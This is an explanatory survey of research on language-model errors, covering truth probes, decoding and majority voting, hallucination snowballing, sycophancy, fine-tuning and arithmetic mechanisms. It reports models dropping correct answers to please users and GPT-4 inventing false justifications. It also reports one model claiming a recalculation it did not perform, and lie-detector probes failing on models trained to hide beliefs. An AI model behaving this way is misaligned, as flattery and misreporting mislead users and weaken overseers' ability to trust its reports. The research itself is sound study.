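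The researchers then looked at the scores the model gave the tokens "YES" and "NO" before choosing between them. "YES" always scored higher, but its lead was usually larger when the conclusion was valid. The size of the lead alone separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887, and subtracting the same constant from every lead raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. The model had mostly distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones, but a strong bias towards "YES" concealed this. Using a probe instead of the lead added 0.076 to the AUC for this model and only 0.008 for Qwen3-8B.

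A bias towards "YES" cannot explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the order of the scores, and subtracting a constant from all of them leaves the order unchanged. The 40% gap should be compared with the probe's gains over the lead, which are about 9% for the smaller Qwen model and less than 1% for the larger one. The gap may be larger in *Inside-Out* because its questions require the model to recall obscure facts from its parameters, whereas Villuri and his co-authors put all the necessary information in the prompt. Neither study shows whether the gap for obscure facts shrinks in larger models.

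### Errors that look like recall

If activations represent truth, they should distinguish right answers from every kind of wrong one. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that activations mostly fail to do this when the error comes from something the model has learned about the subject. For example, a model might wrongly complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", a city that training texts often mention together with Obama. By contrast, if the model says that the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, it probably has no information about her.

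The researchers gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 unfinished sentences of this kind. To find out whether a wrong answer depended on the subject, they blocked the model's attention mechanism from carrying information from the subject's name to later tokens, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they called the error *associated*, and otherwise *unassociated*. Llama completed 3,506 sentences correctly and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

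They then tested how well various signals separated each kind of error from right answers. The table gives the AUCs for Llama.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

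The probes detected ignorance well but were much worse at detecting mistakes about familiar subjects. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something rather than whether what it recalls is true. This fits the earlier finding that a familiar name can switch off a model's default refusal to answer.

Associated errors were hard to detect because the model produced them in much the same way as right answers. When the model made unassociated errors, it had little information about the subject, and its activations at the last token were similar enough across subjects for a probe to learn a common pattern. For both right answers and associated errors, the model added information specific to the subject, so the activations varied widely and overlapped. The researchers found a similar difference when they trained Llama to decline questions it would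 get wrong. After training on unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions that led to such errors, but after training on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

Associated errors resemble right answers partly because the researchers selected these errors for their dependence on the subject, as they acknowledge. But corrupting the activations directly, without touching attention, also affected associated errors and right answers in similar ways. Probes still detected these errors well above chance, with an AUC of 0.69, while the probability of the answer did not help. The activations therefore contain some information about these errors that the output probabilities do not.

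Familiarity with the subject also cannot explain the results of *Inside-Out*, because it is the same for every answer to a given question. The strength of the association between subject and answer is a more plausible explanation. A probe that detected only this association could rank both Honolulu and Chicago above Portland as Obama's birthplace, but it couldn't reliably rank Honolulu above Chicago. A better test would compare the right answer only with wrong answers that are also strongly associated with the subject. The Volvo question comes close, because BMW also makes something called the B58, but it is a single example.

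Associated errors made up only 16% of Llama's mistakes overall, but about 29% of its mistakes on well-known subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views. They accounted for 14% of all answers about those subjects. In these errors, the model has learned something about the subject but answers with the wrong part of what it learned.

### Whether probes detect truth

Levinstein and Herrmann had already raised a more general objection after repeating Azaria and Mitchell's experiment with LLaMA 30b, an older Meta model. Probes trained on other topics classified 81–83% of scientific statements correctly. But when the researchers negated the statements, for example by changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. A probe would fail this way if it detected whether "earth", "orbits" and "sun" belong together rather than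 whether the statement is true, because negation leaves the association intact.

Levinstein and Herrmann also tried Burns and colleagues' method on simple statements and their negations. Its accuracy was 50–57%, and the lowest possible score is 50%. The probes had usually learned which sentence in each pair contained the negation. A probe can satisfy the training formula perfectly this way, by giving every plain statement a 1 and every negated one a 0.

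Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a deeper problem would remain even if better examples fixed these failures. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, and settled truths tend to share other properties, such as being widely believed or easy to verify online. A probe could learn "true and easy to verify online" and pass every available test. Training without labels does not avoid this because, for any property, the probability that a statement is true and has the property and the probability that it is false or lacks the property always add up to 1.

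Later work has partly answered the objection about negation. Lennart Bürger and colleagues (2024) found two signals in the activations, one that tracks truth whether or not a sentence is negated, and another that reverses when the sentence is negated. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) traced these signals through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. In some early layers, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" misclassified almost every negated sentence. By the middle layers, such probes classified both kinds well. The choice of layer cannot fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they probed late layers, though they used an older model and more varied statements. Poulis and colleagues also found that truth was harder to read from the activations when the model had to count or calculate to determine it.

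Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested whether probes trained on one kind of truth work on others. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds, including facts, logic and fiction, worked well on the other four. They were barely better than chance (an AUC of about 0.55) at detecting sycophantic answers, in which the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, so a general signal can exist even when narrower probes miss it. This does not answer Levinstein and Herrmann's deeper objection, because more varied training rules out only some of the properties that coincide with truth.

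*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the problem may lie partly in the models themselves. The researchers added typos to statements, changed the word order or translated them into French and Spanish, then trained new probes on the altered text. Across ten models with up to 70 billion parameters, true and false statements became harder to separate as the text grew less like typical training text. Because the probes were trained on the altered text, their failure to transfer from one kind of text to another cannot explain this. It also happened when the researchers kept only multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly. How well a model separates true from false statements therefore seems to depend partly on wording that should not matter, which is a form of incoherence.

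Probes are also unreliable when models produce falsehoods deliberately. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, asked three models to play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and found that many of the eight published probes they tested failed. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested two kinds of probe on 31 open models with up to a trillion parameters. When prompts led the models to lie, the probes worked better on more capable models, but they worked much worse on 13 models that researchers had trained to hold hidden beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

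### Whether unused information counts as knowledge

Even if a probe can read the truth from a model's activations, that may not show what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with a person whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The person makes accurate forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice. These forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but he doesn't believe them, since he buys shares according to his own predictions. Similarly, a probe can extract accurate information that plays no part in the model's answers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) therefore includes the model's use of the information among its conditions for attributing beliefs to the model.

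Researchers can test whether a model uses the signal that a probe reads by changing the activations in that direction and seeing whether the answers change. Ying and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B on the questions in SimpleQA Verified, measuring the ratio of the right answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type. Changing the signals for particular kinds of truth raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while changing the general signal lowered it by about 7%. The changes had very little effect when the model initially favoured the wrong answer. They were small and affected only one layer, so the model may still use these signals, but the results give no reason to think that the general signal guides its answers to factual questions.

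Gekhman and his co-authors compare their most extreme cases to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. The comparison fits when the model itself can pick out the right answer. Gemma almost never generates "Volvo Buses", but it gives that answer a P(True) of 0.98. This is only partial recognition, because it gives "BMW Group" the same score, though the information does affect the model's output. If a model could reliably recognise an answer this way, we could reasonably say that it knew the fact but had trouble producing it.

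When only a probe can identify the right answer, the researchers have supplied both the answer and the means of recognising it. This shouldn't be called knowledge unless the model can use the same information somewhere, for example after thinking or in reply to a different question. Until someone shows that it can, it is more accurate to say that the model contains information it does not use. That is still evidence against the claim that the model never learned the fact, but it is much weaker evidence against Marcus's charge of incoherence.

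## Errors from sampling, word-by-word generation and chat training

When a model favours the right answer but doesn't give it while generating text, asking the same question repeatedly or changing the decoding rule can reveal that answer without a probe.

### How generation can miss the favoured answer

In the invented Boardwalk example, greedy decoding misses "Oasis" (0.40) because "The" (0.45) is a slightly more probable first token.

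Sampling can avoid this error, but it introduces others. How often depends on the temperature T, which changes each token's probability pᵢ to:

pᵢ^(1/T) / (sum of pⱼ^(1/T) over all tokens j)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower values make the most likely token even more likely, and higher values make the probabilities more equal. The table shows the chance of picking the right first token in two invented cases. In the Boardwalk case, the remaining 0.15 is the probability of "Happy", the start of "Happy Mondays".

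| Temperature | Right token 0.90, wrong token 0.10 | "Oasis" 0.40, "The" 0.45, "Happy" 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | almost 100% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 42% |
| 1 | 90% | 40% |
| 2 | 75% | 37% |

If the model gives the right token a high probability, lowering the temperature makes sampling errors rarer. But if the right token, "Oasis", is slightly less probable than "The", greedy decoding makes the same error on every run, while sampling outputs "Oasis" about two times in five.

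Rare slips also add up. If each of the 100 claims in an answer has a 1% chance of containing a slip, the answer has a 63% chance of containing at least one slip.

### What a majority vote can repair

A simple way to remove slips is to sample many answers and keep the most common one. At a temperature of 1, "Oasis" makes up 40% of the samples and "The Stone Roses" 18%, so "Oasis" would be the most common answer in a set of 32 samples about nine times in ten.

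Voting makes a model give its most probable answer more consistently, whether or not that answer is true, so it lowers accuracy when the most probable answer is wrong. Suppose there are only two plausible answers, as with the two protein variants in the sotorasib example. A vote over 33 samples is right 88% of the time if each sample has a 60% chance of being right, but only 12% of the time if each has a 40% chance.

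The most common answer can also depend on the temperature, which is applied to each token separately, not to the complete answer. Suppose that after "The", six other band names share the probability left over from "Stone Roses". At a temperature of 0.2, "The Stone Roses" would then make up 64% of the samples, and a vote would usually choose it.

### How one false statement leads to another

A model cannot change a token after generating it, and every later token depends on that token. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, showed how this can produce false statements that the model would otherwise reject. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 whether any senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania. GPT-4 answered yes and named John P. Hale, but in a separate conversation it correctly answered that Hale had gone to Bowdoin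 College.

The experiment used 1,500 yes-or-no questions: 500 about senators, 500 about whether a number was prime, and 500 about whether a list of flights connected two cities. GPT-4 and ChatGPT both began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. GPT-4 was right on only 16.6% of the questions and ChatGPT on 39.9%. When the models were wrong, they always justified their answer, for example with a false factorisation or a flight that was not on the list. When the researchers asked each model about the false claims in its justifications in a new conversation, GPT-4 rejected 87% of them and ChatGPT rejected 67%.

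The right verdict on a false claim was always "No", so a model that tended to say "No" would also have appeared to recognise its mistakes. But GPT-4 had wrongly said "Yes" to most of the questions about senators and flights, which makes a general bias towards "No" unlikely. Other evidence suggests that committing to an answer early caused the errors. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step", the errors about senators disappeared, and the error rate fell to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 made little difference, so the errors were not merely due to chance in sampling the first word.

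They suggest that beam search could help. This method keeps several partial answers and compares their total probabilities as they grow. With two partial answers to the Boardwalk question, it would start with both "The" and "Oasis" and then select "Oasis" as the more probable complete answer. They could not test beam search because OpenAI's interface did not offer it.

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) looked for snowballing in open models newer than ChatGPT and GPT-4, including Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. He split their long answers into separate claims and checked each one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a claim was 1.71 times as likely to be false if the claim before it was false. In the smallest model, the ratio was 1.08.

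Chakrabarti's figures do not support his conclusion that larger models are less reliable. After a true claim, the chance that the next one was false was 74% for the smallest model and 29% for the larger one. Multiplying by the ratios gives the chance after a false claim, which was about 80% for the smallest model and 50% for the larger one. On one set of questions, the 32-billion-parameter model's rate of false claims more than doubled over the course of its answers, from 11% to about 28%, but remained below the smallest model's rate, which rose from 63% to about 72%.

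False claims could also cluster because some parts of a topic are harder than others. To test whether one false claim leads to another, Chakrabarti used a stronger model to adjust the next-token probabilities between a false claim and the next claim. This prevented 21–60% of the false claims that would otherwise have come next. He kept the average disagreement between the two models fixed, but the stronger model's knowledge may still have contributed to the effect. The results make snowballing in newer models plausible but, unlike the main finding in 2023, do not show that the models could have recognised the later claims as false.

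Thinking lets a model postpone its answer, but the model can still commit to an answer too early while thinking. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives an example from gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. When asked about an honour from an AI association, the model first wrote "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and became more confident in its wrong answer. With more thinking, wrong answers like this tended to appear earlier and recur more often.

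### Training a model to recall what it already has

Decoding rules can only use the probabilities a model already assigns. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested whether further training could make correct answers more probable without teaching the model the facts involved.

They used reinforcement learning to train three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models had to answer each question with a single name or phrase, without reasoning first. For each training question, the model sampled five answers, and a larger model graded each one 1 for right or 0 for wrong. Training then raised the probability of the answers that scored above the group's average and lowered that of the others. If all five were wrong, their scores were equal, so the model learned nothing from them about which answer to prefer.

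The researchers removed every test question about the same fact as a training question, because the model could have learned those answers during training. They also checked 200 grades against human judgments and found that the grader had never accepted an answer that people rejected.

The table shows the percentage of test questions that each model answered correctly before and after training, using greedy decoding.

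| Questions | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (real Google searches) | 30.2 → 46.4 | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.4 → 34.1 |
| TriviaQA | 63.5 → 69.9 | 54.9 → 65.9 | 49.4 → 59.9 |
| PopQA | 23.5 → 31.4 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 17.0 → 22.3 |
| SimpleQA | 5.4 → 4.7 | 3.6 → 4.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

The average relative gain was about 27%, or 36% without SimpleQA. Larger models improved too, with Qwen2.5-72B rising from 34.6% to 49.6% on Natural Questions. Ordinary fine-tuning on the right answers helped much less, raising Qwen2.5-7B from 21.4% to 23.7% on the same questions.

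Taking a majority vote over 32 samples from the untrained models also helped only slightly, and using 8 or 64 samples instead made no real difference. So when these models gave a wrong answer, their most frequent answer was usually wrong too.

To find out which errors the training repaired, Yang and colleagues took the test questions that the models had got wrong with greedy decoding before training. For each question, they sampled 128 answers from the untrained model, counted how many were right, and then checked whether the trained model got the question right.

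| Right answers among 128 samples before training | Share of errors repaired |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6–13% |
| 9–16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

The bottom row contains real cases like the Boardwalk example, in which greedy decoding missed an answer that the model gave in at least half of its samples. Voting would usually have corrected these errors too, but it helped little overall, so they must have been rare.

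Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k sampled answers is correct. On this measure, the trained models did about as well with one or two samples as the untrained ones did with 16 or 32. With 256 samples each, the gap had narrowed substantially, because the untrained models could already produce, though rarely, many of the right answers.

Yang and his co-authors conclude that the training improved access to stored facts and did not add new ones. The strongest argument for this is that the training questions did not contain the tested facts, so the information must already have been in the parameters. The results at 256 samples are weaker evidence, because a model guessing at random among 50 candidates would have a more than 99% chance of naming the right one at least once in that many attempts.

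Luck does not easily explain the repairs. If a model gave the right answer in 9–16 of 128 samples, that answer's probability was around 10%. If training had promoted one of the model's existing answers at random, in proportion to its probability, it would have chosen the right one about 10% of the time, not 52%. Something in the parameters must have favoured the right answer more than the model's output before training suggested. Some of the gain could come from learning what kind of answer the questions called for, such as a full name. But training on one set of questions also improved accuracy on others, so the gain did not come only from learning one set's style.

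The researchers also tested which training questions helped most. About 18% of the training data consisted of questions that the model had never answered correctly in 128 samples. Training on these alone produced 83% of the gain from training on all the questions, compared with 31% for the same number of questions that the model usually got right. During training, the model occasionally answered one of the hard questions correctly, and the reward then made that answer more likely.

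The SimpleQA results limit this conclusion. None of the three models improved by more than one percentage point, and two got worse. Yang and colleagues point out that the models rarely answered these questions correctly, so there was little to reward. That cannot be the whole explanation, because models trained on the easier questions also improved little on SimpleQA. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* reports a similar result for gpt-oss-20b, which was allowed to think. Reinforcement learning on TriviaQA raised its accuracy on that dataset from 60.1% to 70.0%, but its SimpleQA accuracy rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, which was not statistically significant. Either the models had never stored most of these obscure facts, or they had stored them too weakly for this training to help.

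### Repeating what people wrongly believe

Some wrong answers are a model's most likely answers because people often give them. In 2022, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans introduced TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis. A model that has learned to predict human text may give such an answer a high probability even if its training text also contains the correction. Sampling several answers and taking the most common one would make this kind of error more consistent.

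These errors begin in pre-training, but chat training can change how often a model makes them. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared five families of models before and after chat training. Chat training changed accuracy by up to 17 percentage points on TruthfulQA, but by only a few points on three other sets of questions. So whether a model repeats a misconception seems to depend on how it has learned to answer as well as on which facts it has stored.

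### Giving way when a user objects

Chat models can also be sycophantic, abandoning a right answer when a user disagrees, even if the user gives no reason. Yao and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly. They measured how firmly the model held its answer by comparing its probability with that of a wrong option:

lead = log(probability of the model's answer / probability of the wrong option)

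A suggestion such as "I think the answer is B" makes B more probable, but the model switches to B only if B becomes more probable than its original answer. If the model initially gives that answer a probability of 90% and B 5%, the suggestion has to increase the ratio of B's probability to that of the original answer by a factor of more than 18.

Chat training made the leads about two to twenty times as large. Chat-trained models therefore switched less often than the base models, which had only been pre-trained, when the suggestion came before the question. But they became much less stable when the user objected to an answer they had already given. When the user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers, and almost always kept the ones they held firmly. The chat-trained models gave up more than half of their weakly held answers and 6–52%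 of their firmest ones.

Naming a wrong alternative had an even stronger effect. Chat-trained models switched to it on 61–100% of questions. OLMo-2 abandoned all of its firmest answers, while the chat version of Qwen2.5 abandoned only about a quarter. For OLMo-2, the size of the lead no longer mattered, which suggests it had learned to comply with objections rather than weigh them as evidence.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 models through 741 stages of training and found that most already gave way to users before chat training. In OLMo-3 7B, the tendency rose sharply late in pre-training, when its developers added examples of instructions and replies. Chat training strengthened or weakened the tendency, depending on the model, and largely determined which questions it affected. Huang and Cai mostly asked for moral judgments and supplied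 the model's first answer themselves, while Yao and colleagues let the models choose their own answers to factual questions. Several of Huang and Cai's models were also newer and had been pre-trained on more text resembling conversation.

Objections can also correct errors, so a fair test has to count changes in both directions. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two small models dropped about 42% of their right answers after an objection but corrected only 12–14% of their wrong ones. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) finds that these two rates become about equal in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Even at equal rates, an accurate model loses more right answers than it gains. If it starts with 80 right and 20 wrong answers and changes a fifth of each, it loses 16 and gains 4.

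Stronger models respond to objections in very different ways. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) gave six commercial models calculations with known answers and then disputed the models' replies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the calculation. Under most of the polite objections, the share of its replies with visible working rose from 15% to 70–91%, and most of those replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without recalculating. In one case, it announced a recalculation but showed no working and gave a new wrong number. Counting only how often the models changed their answers would not distinguish these two behaviours.

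A user may also offer an argument, which gives the model more reason to reconsider. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed seven models an argument for a wrong option after the models had answered correctly. Qwen3.5-35B gave up 17.5% of its right answers, GPT-5.1 gave up 23.4%, and Llama-3.1-8B gave up 97.3%. GPT-5.1's rate rose to 30.4% when the researchers told it that it had written the argument in an earlier session. The models had thinking switched off. With it on, they might have examined the arguments first and resisted more of them.

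A model that drops a right answer under pressure still has the fact stored, since its parameters are unchanged and it can give the right answer again in a new conversation. Such reversals are better evidence about what makes a model change its answer than about what it has stored.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not have

By contrast, chat training changes the parameters and can damage a model's recall. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew well and 8,000 that were new to it. They tested it on other facts it had known before the fine-tuning. Accuracy reached 93% early in training, while the model was learning the question format, but fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. When they trained it only on familiar facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

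The researchers considered three explanations. The new facts might have used up limited storage, trained the model to answer even when it lacked the relevant knowledge, or interfered with similar old facts. To test these, they taught the model invented facts about two kinds of names. Some resembled real names, such as the fictional city "Bergadena", and others were random codes. Facts about realistic names caused more errors as their number grew. A million facts about random codes caused almost none, even though they too took up storage and trained the model to answer unfamiliar questions. This favours the interference explanation. For example, after learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan.

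The researchers avoided most of this damage by penalising the model for moving too far from its earlier output probabilities. The model still learned nearly as many new facts, and its accuracy on old ones fell by only about two points. On a more realistic collection of chat examples, accuracy on old facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7 points with the penalty. These figures don't show whether the lost facts were erased or only became harder to recall.

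Training on unfamiliar facts can also make a model more likely to make things up about subjects it never knew. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) removed claims from chat-training examples if the base model could not consistently recall them. They then asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people. With the original examples, 36% of the claims were true. With the edited ones, 56% were true, but the model was more cautious. It declined to write 252 of the biographies instead of 4, and the total number of true claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561.

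### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how many errors sampling could explain. For each question a model got wrong with greedy decoding, they sampled another 15 answers. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer, and inconsistent otherwise. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

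When a model's answer varies from run to run, random sampling explains why it is wrong on some runs and not others. If the right answer is the most common, the error is a slip, and taking the most common answer from several runs will usually correct it. But if the wrong answers are scattered and the right one is no more common than the others, the model is probably guessing. Sampling then determines which wrong answer appears, and the model errs because it does not have the fact or cannot recall it.

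Sampling cannot explain a wrong answer that a model gives nearly every time. The error must have another cause, such as a misconception in the training text, a failure of recall or a faulty procedure. Common misconceptions are probably not the main cause of the errors that Tan and colleagues found. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. If the errors mostly came from common misconceptions, we would expect models trained on similar text to have more errors in common.

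Repetition also makes errors harder to detect. Semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues' measure of how much a model's answers vary in meaning, separated inconsistent errors from right answers with AUCs of 0.82–0.92. It did about as well as guessing, or worse, on self-consistent errors, which the model repeats across samples. Chakrabarti found that semantic entropy was also a weaker signal of false claims when they followed other false claims. Once a false statement is in the context, the model's next false claim may vary little between samples.

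Tan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which can make an error look more stable than it is. Suppose a model has two possible one-token answers and gives the wrong one a probability of 80%. At a temperature of 1, the chance that all 15 samples are wrong is 4%. At 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 94%, and the chance of 15 identical errors is 40%. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it would give the wrong answer every time.

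A model that repeats a wrong answer at a temperature of 1 may still have stored the right one. In *Inside-Out*, probes ranked some right answers highest even though the models had never generated them in 1,000 attempts. Reinforcement learning also corrected 6–13% of the errors for which the right answer had not appeared in 128 samples. A repeated error therefore shows which answer a model favours under the test conditions, but we need other tests to find out whether it has stored the right one.

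## Errors in counting, arithmetic and reasoning

A model can have all the facts a question requires and still get the answer wrong, because its method for combining them works only in some cases. Counting letters is a simple example.

### Why a model can spell a word but miscount its letters

Language models read text as tokens, which don't show how a word is spelled. To count the Rs in "strawberry" in one step, a model must have learned that the token "str" contains one R, "aw" none and "berry" two, and must add these to get three. The usual wrong answer, two, could come from missing the R in "str" or counting the double R in "berry" once.

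Models learn a good deal about spelling. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, trained probes on 16 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. They put each word in a sentence unrelated to its spelling, such as 'The word "cat" appears in this sentence', and tested the probes on new words. In every model, the probes predicted a word's first and last letters from the activations at its own tokens better than they could be predicted from its length and its set of letters. About 70% of this information was already in the numbers that the model looks up for each token before any other computation.

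*Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) reports that models could recognise letters but not count them. How common a word was made no significant difference, which is hard to explain if the models simply hadn't learned to spell rarer words. Errors depended most on how many letters occurred more than once, and most models failed when a letter appeared more than twice. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) forced models to take in words one letter at a time, and rejects tokens as the explanation for miscounting. But words rarely appear in that form in training data, so the change may have removed one difficulty and added another.

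Writing out a word's letters can help a model count them. According to *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024), GPT-4 correctly counted the Rs in "strawberry" when asked to list the letters first. The list makes each letter a separate item in the context, so the model no longer has to work out the spelling of whole tokens when it counts. It still has to keep a tally, and the voice model that spelled "seventeen" correctly apparently went wrong at that step.

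Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, tested whether open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters represent letter counts internally. They used 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with the right answers split equally among 1, 2 and 3. The models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing, and the Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" to most questions. Yet probes at the word's last token usually identified the right count with more than 80% accuracy. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models compute the count and that their final layers then suppress it.

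The evidence for this conclusion has two weaknesses. The researchers traced the suppression only in questions that the models got wrong, where a wrong answer must overtake the right one at some point before the output. A probe can also predict a count from indirect clues, since long words tend to contain more repeated letters. Acharya and colleagues found that their probes for counts did better than such clues only on examples chosen to make the clues useless. Even on those examples, the probes identified the number of different letters in a word only 8 to 10 percentage points more often than always guessing the most common answer would. We therefore have better evidence that models store spelling than that they have already counted the letters.

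Recent chatbots correctly count the Rs in "strawberry", but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that in November 2025 slight variations could still cause errors in the leading models. These variations included made-up words and "strawberry" with an extra R. The paper also presents signs that developers had trained models on the original question. The examples are hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. Unusual spellings also produce unusual tokens, so a model may have got the spelling wrong rather than the count.

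### How models add two numbers

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does short sums such as 36 + 59. They found that it uses two parallel paths instead of adding column by column. One path estimates the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activating a feature for sums near 92. The other path handles only the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activating a feature for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. The estimate can be rough because the last digit identifies the correct sum as long as the estimate is less than five away from it.

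When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The model could have learned to describe this school method from text without ever using it to calculate, so a correct description of a rule is poor evidence that a model follows it. The mismatch between the model's description and its calculation does not mean that the answer was a guess, because the two paths reliably lead to it.

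The parts of this method are quite general. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic references. In one reference, the model had to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The answer is 1995, which is 36 added to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model had evidently learned a piece of the addition table that it could use in many settings, rather than a separate answer for each.

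*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes a looser method, a "bag of heuristics", in four open models. Given 226 − 68, one neuron (a single unit of the network) responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and makes every number in that range more likely. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. Each has a small effect, but together they make 158 the most likely answer. In the main model studied, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the arithmetic behaviour. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on the problems that fitted it by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%.

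The problems that the model got wrong fitted at least as many patterns as the problems it got right, so the model did not lack relevant rules. But the rules' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) suggests that addition is more like a single rule. In the three models studied, the activations represent each number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles. One of these circles is like a clock face with ten hours. The number 36 points to 6, and adding 59 turns the hand nine hours further, to 5. Middle layers combine the helices for the two numbers into one for their sum, and later layers turn this into an answer.

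These accounts may describe the same process at different scales. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could be one of many that read the position on the clock. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) also notes that heuristics and exact computation can coexist in one model.

### What happens when the numbers get longer

A model that has learned a rule for addition, rather than a set of separate short sums, should be able to add numbers of any length. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) reports that a small Llama model did not learn such a rule even when its internal representations of sums improved. Its accuracy still collapsed when the numbers had more digits than those in its training.

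In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested larger models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They generated 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits and told the models to write only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

Most of the errors were one of two kinds. In one kind, misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had moved a few places sideways, for example by treating 555,555 + 123,456 as 555,555 + 1,234,560. The way numbers are split into tokens probably contributes to this. GPT-5 receives digits in groups of three from the left, with any remainder in a shorter group at the end, and it was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

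The other kind is a wrong carry in a borderline case, where a column adds up to 9 or 10. Compare:

4,517 + 3,482 = 7,999

4,517 + 3,483 = 8,000

The first digit of the answer depends on the last digits of the two numbers. In school addition we work from right to left, but a model that writes only the answer has to start with the first digit. Misalignments and borderline carries together accounted for 62.9% of GPT-5's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

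Bie and colleagues found that the carrying errors behaved much like independent accidents. If a model gets each borderline carry wrong with probability p, it gets a problem with n of them right with probability:

P(correct) = (1 − p)ⁿ

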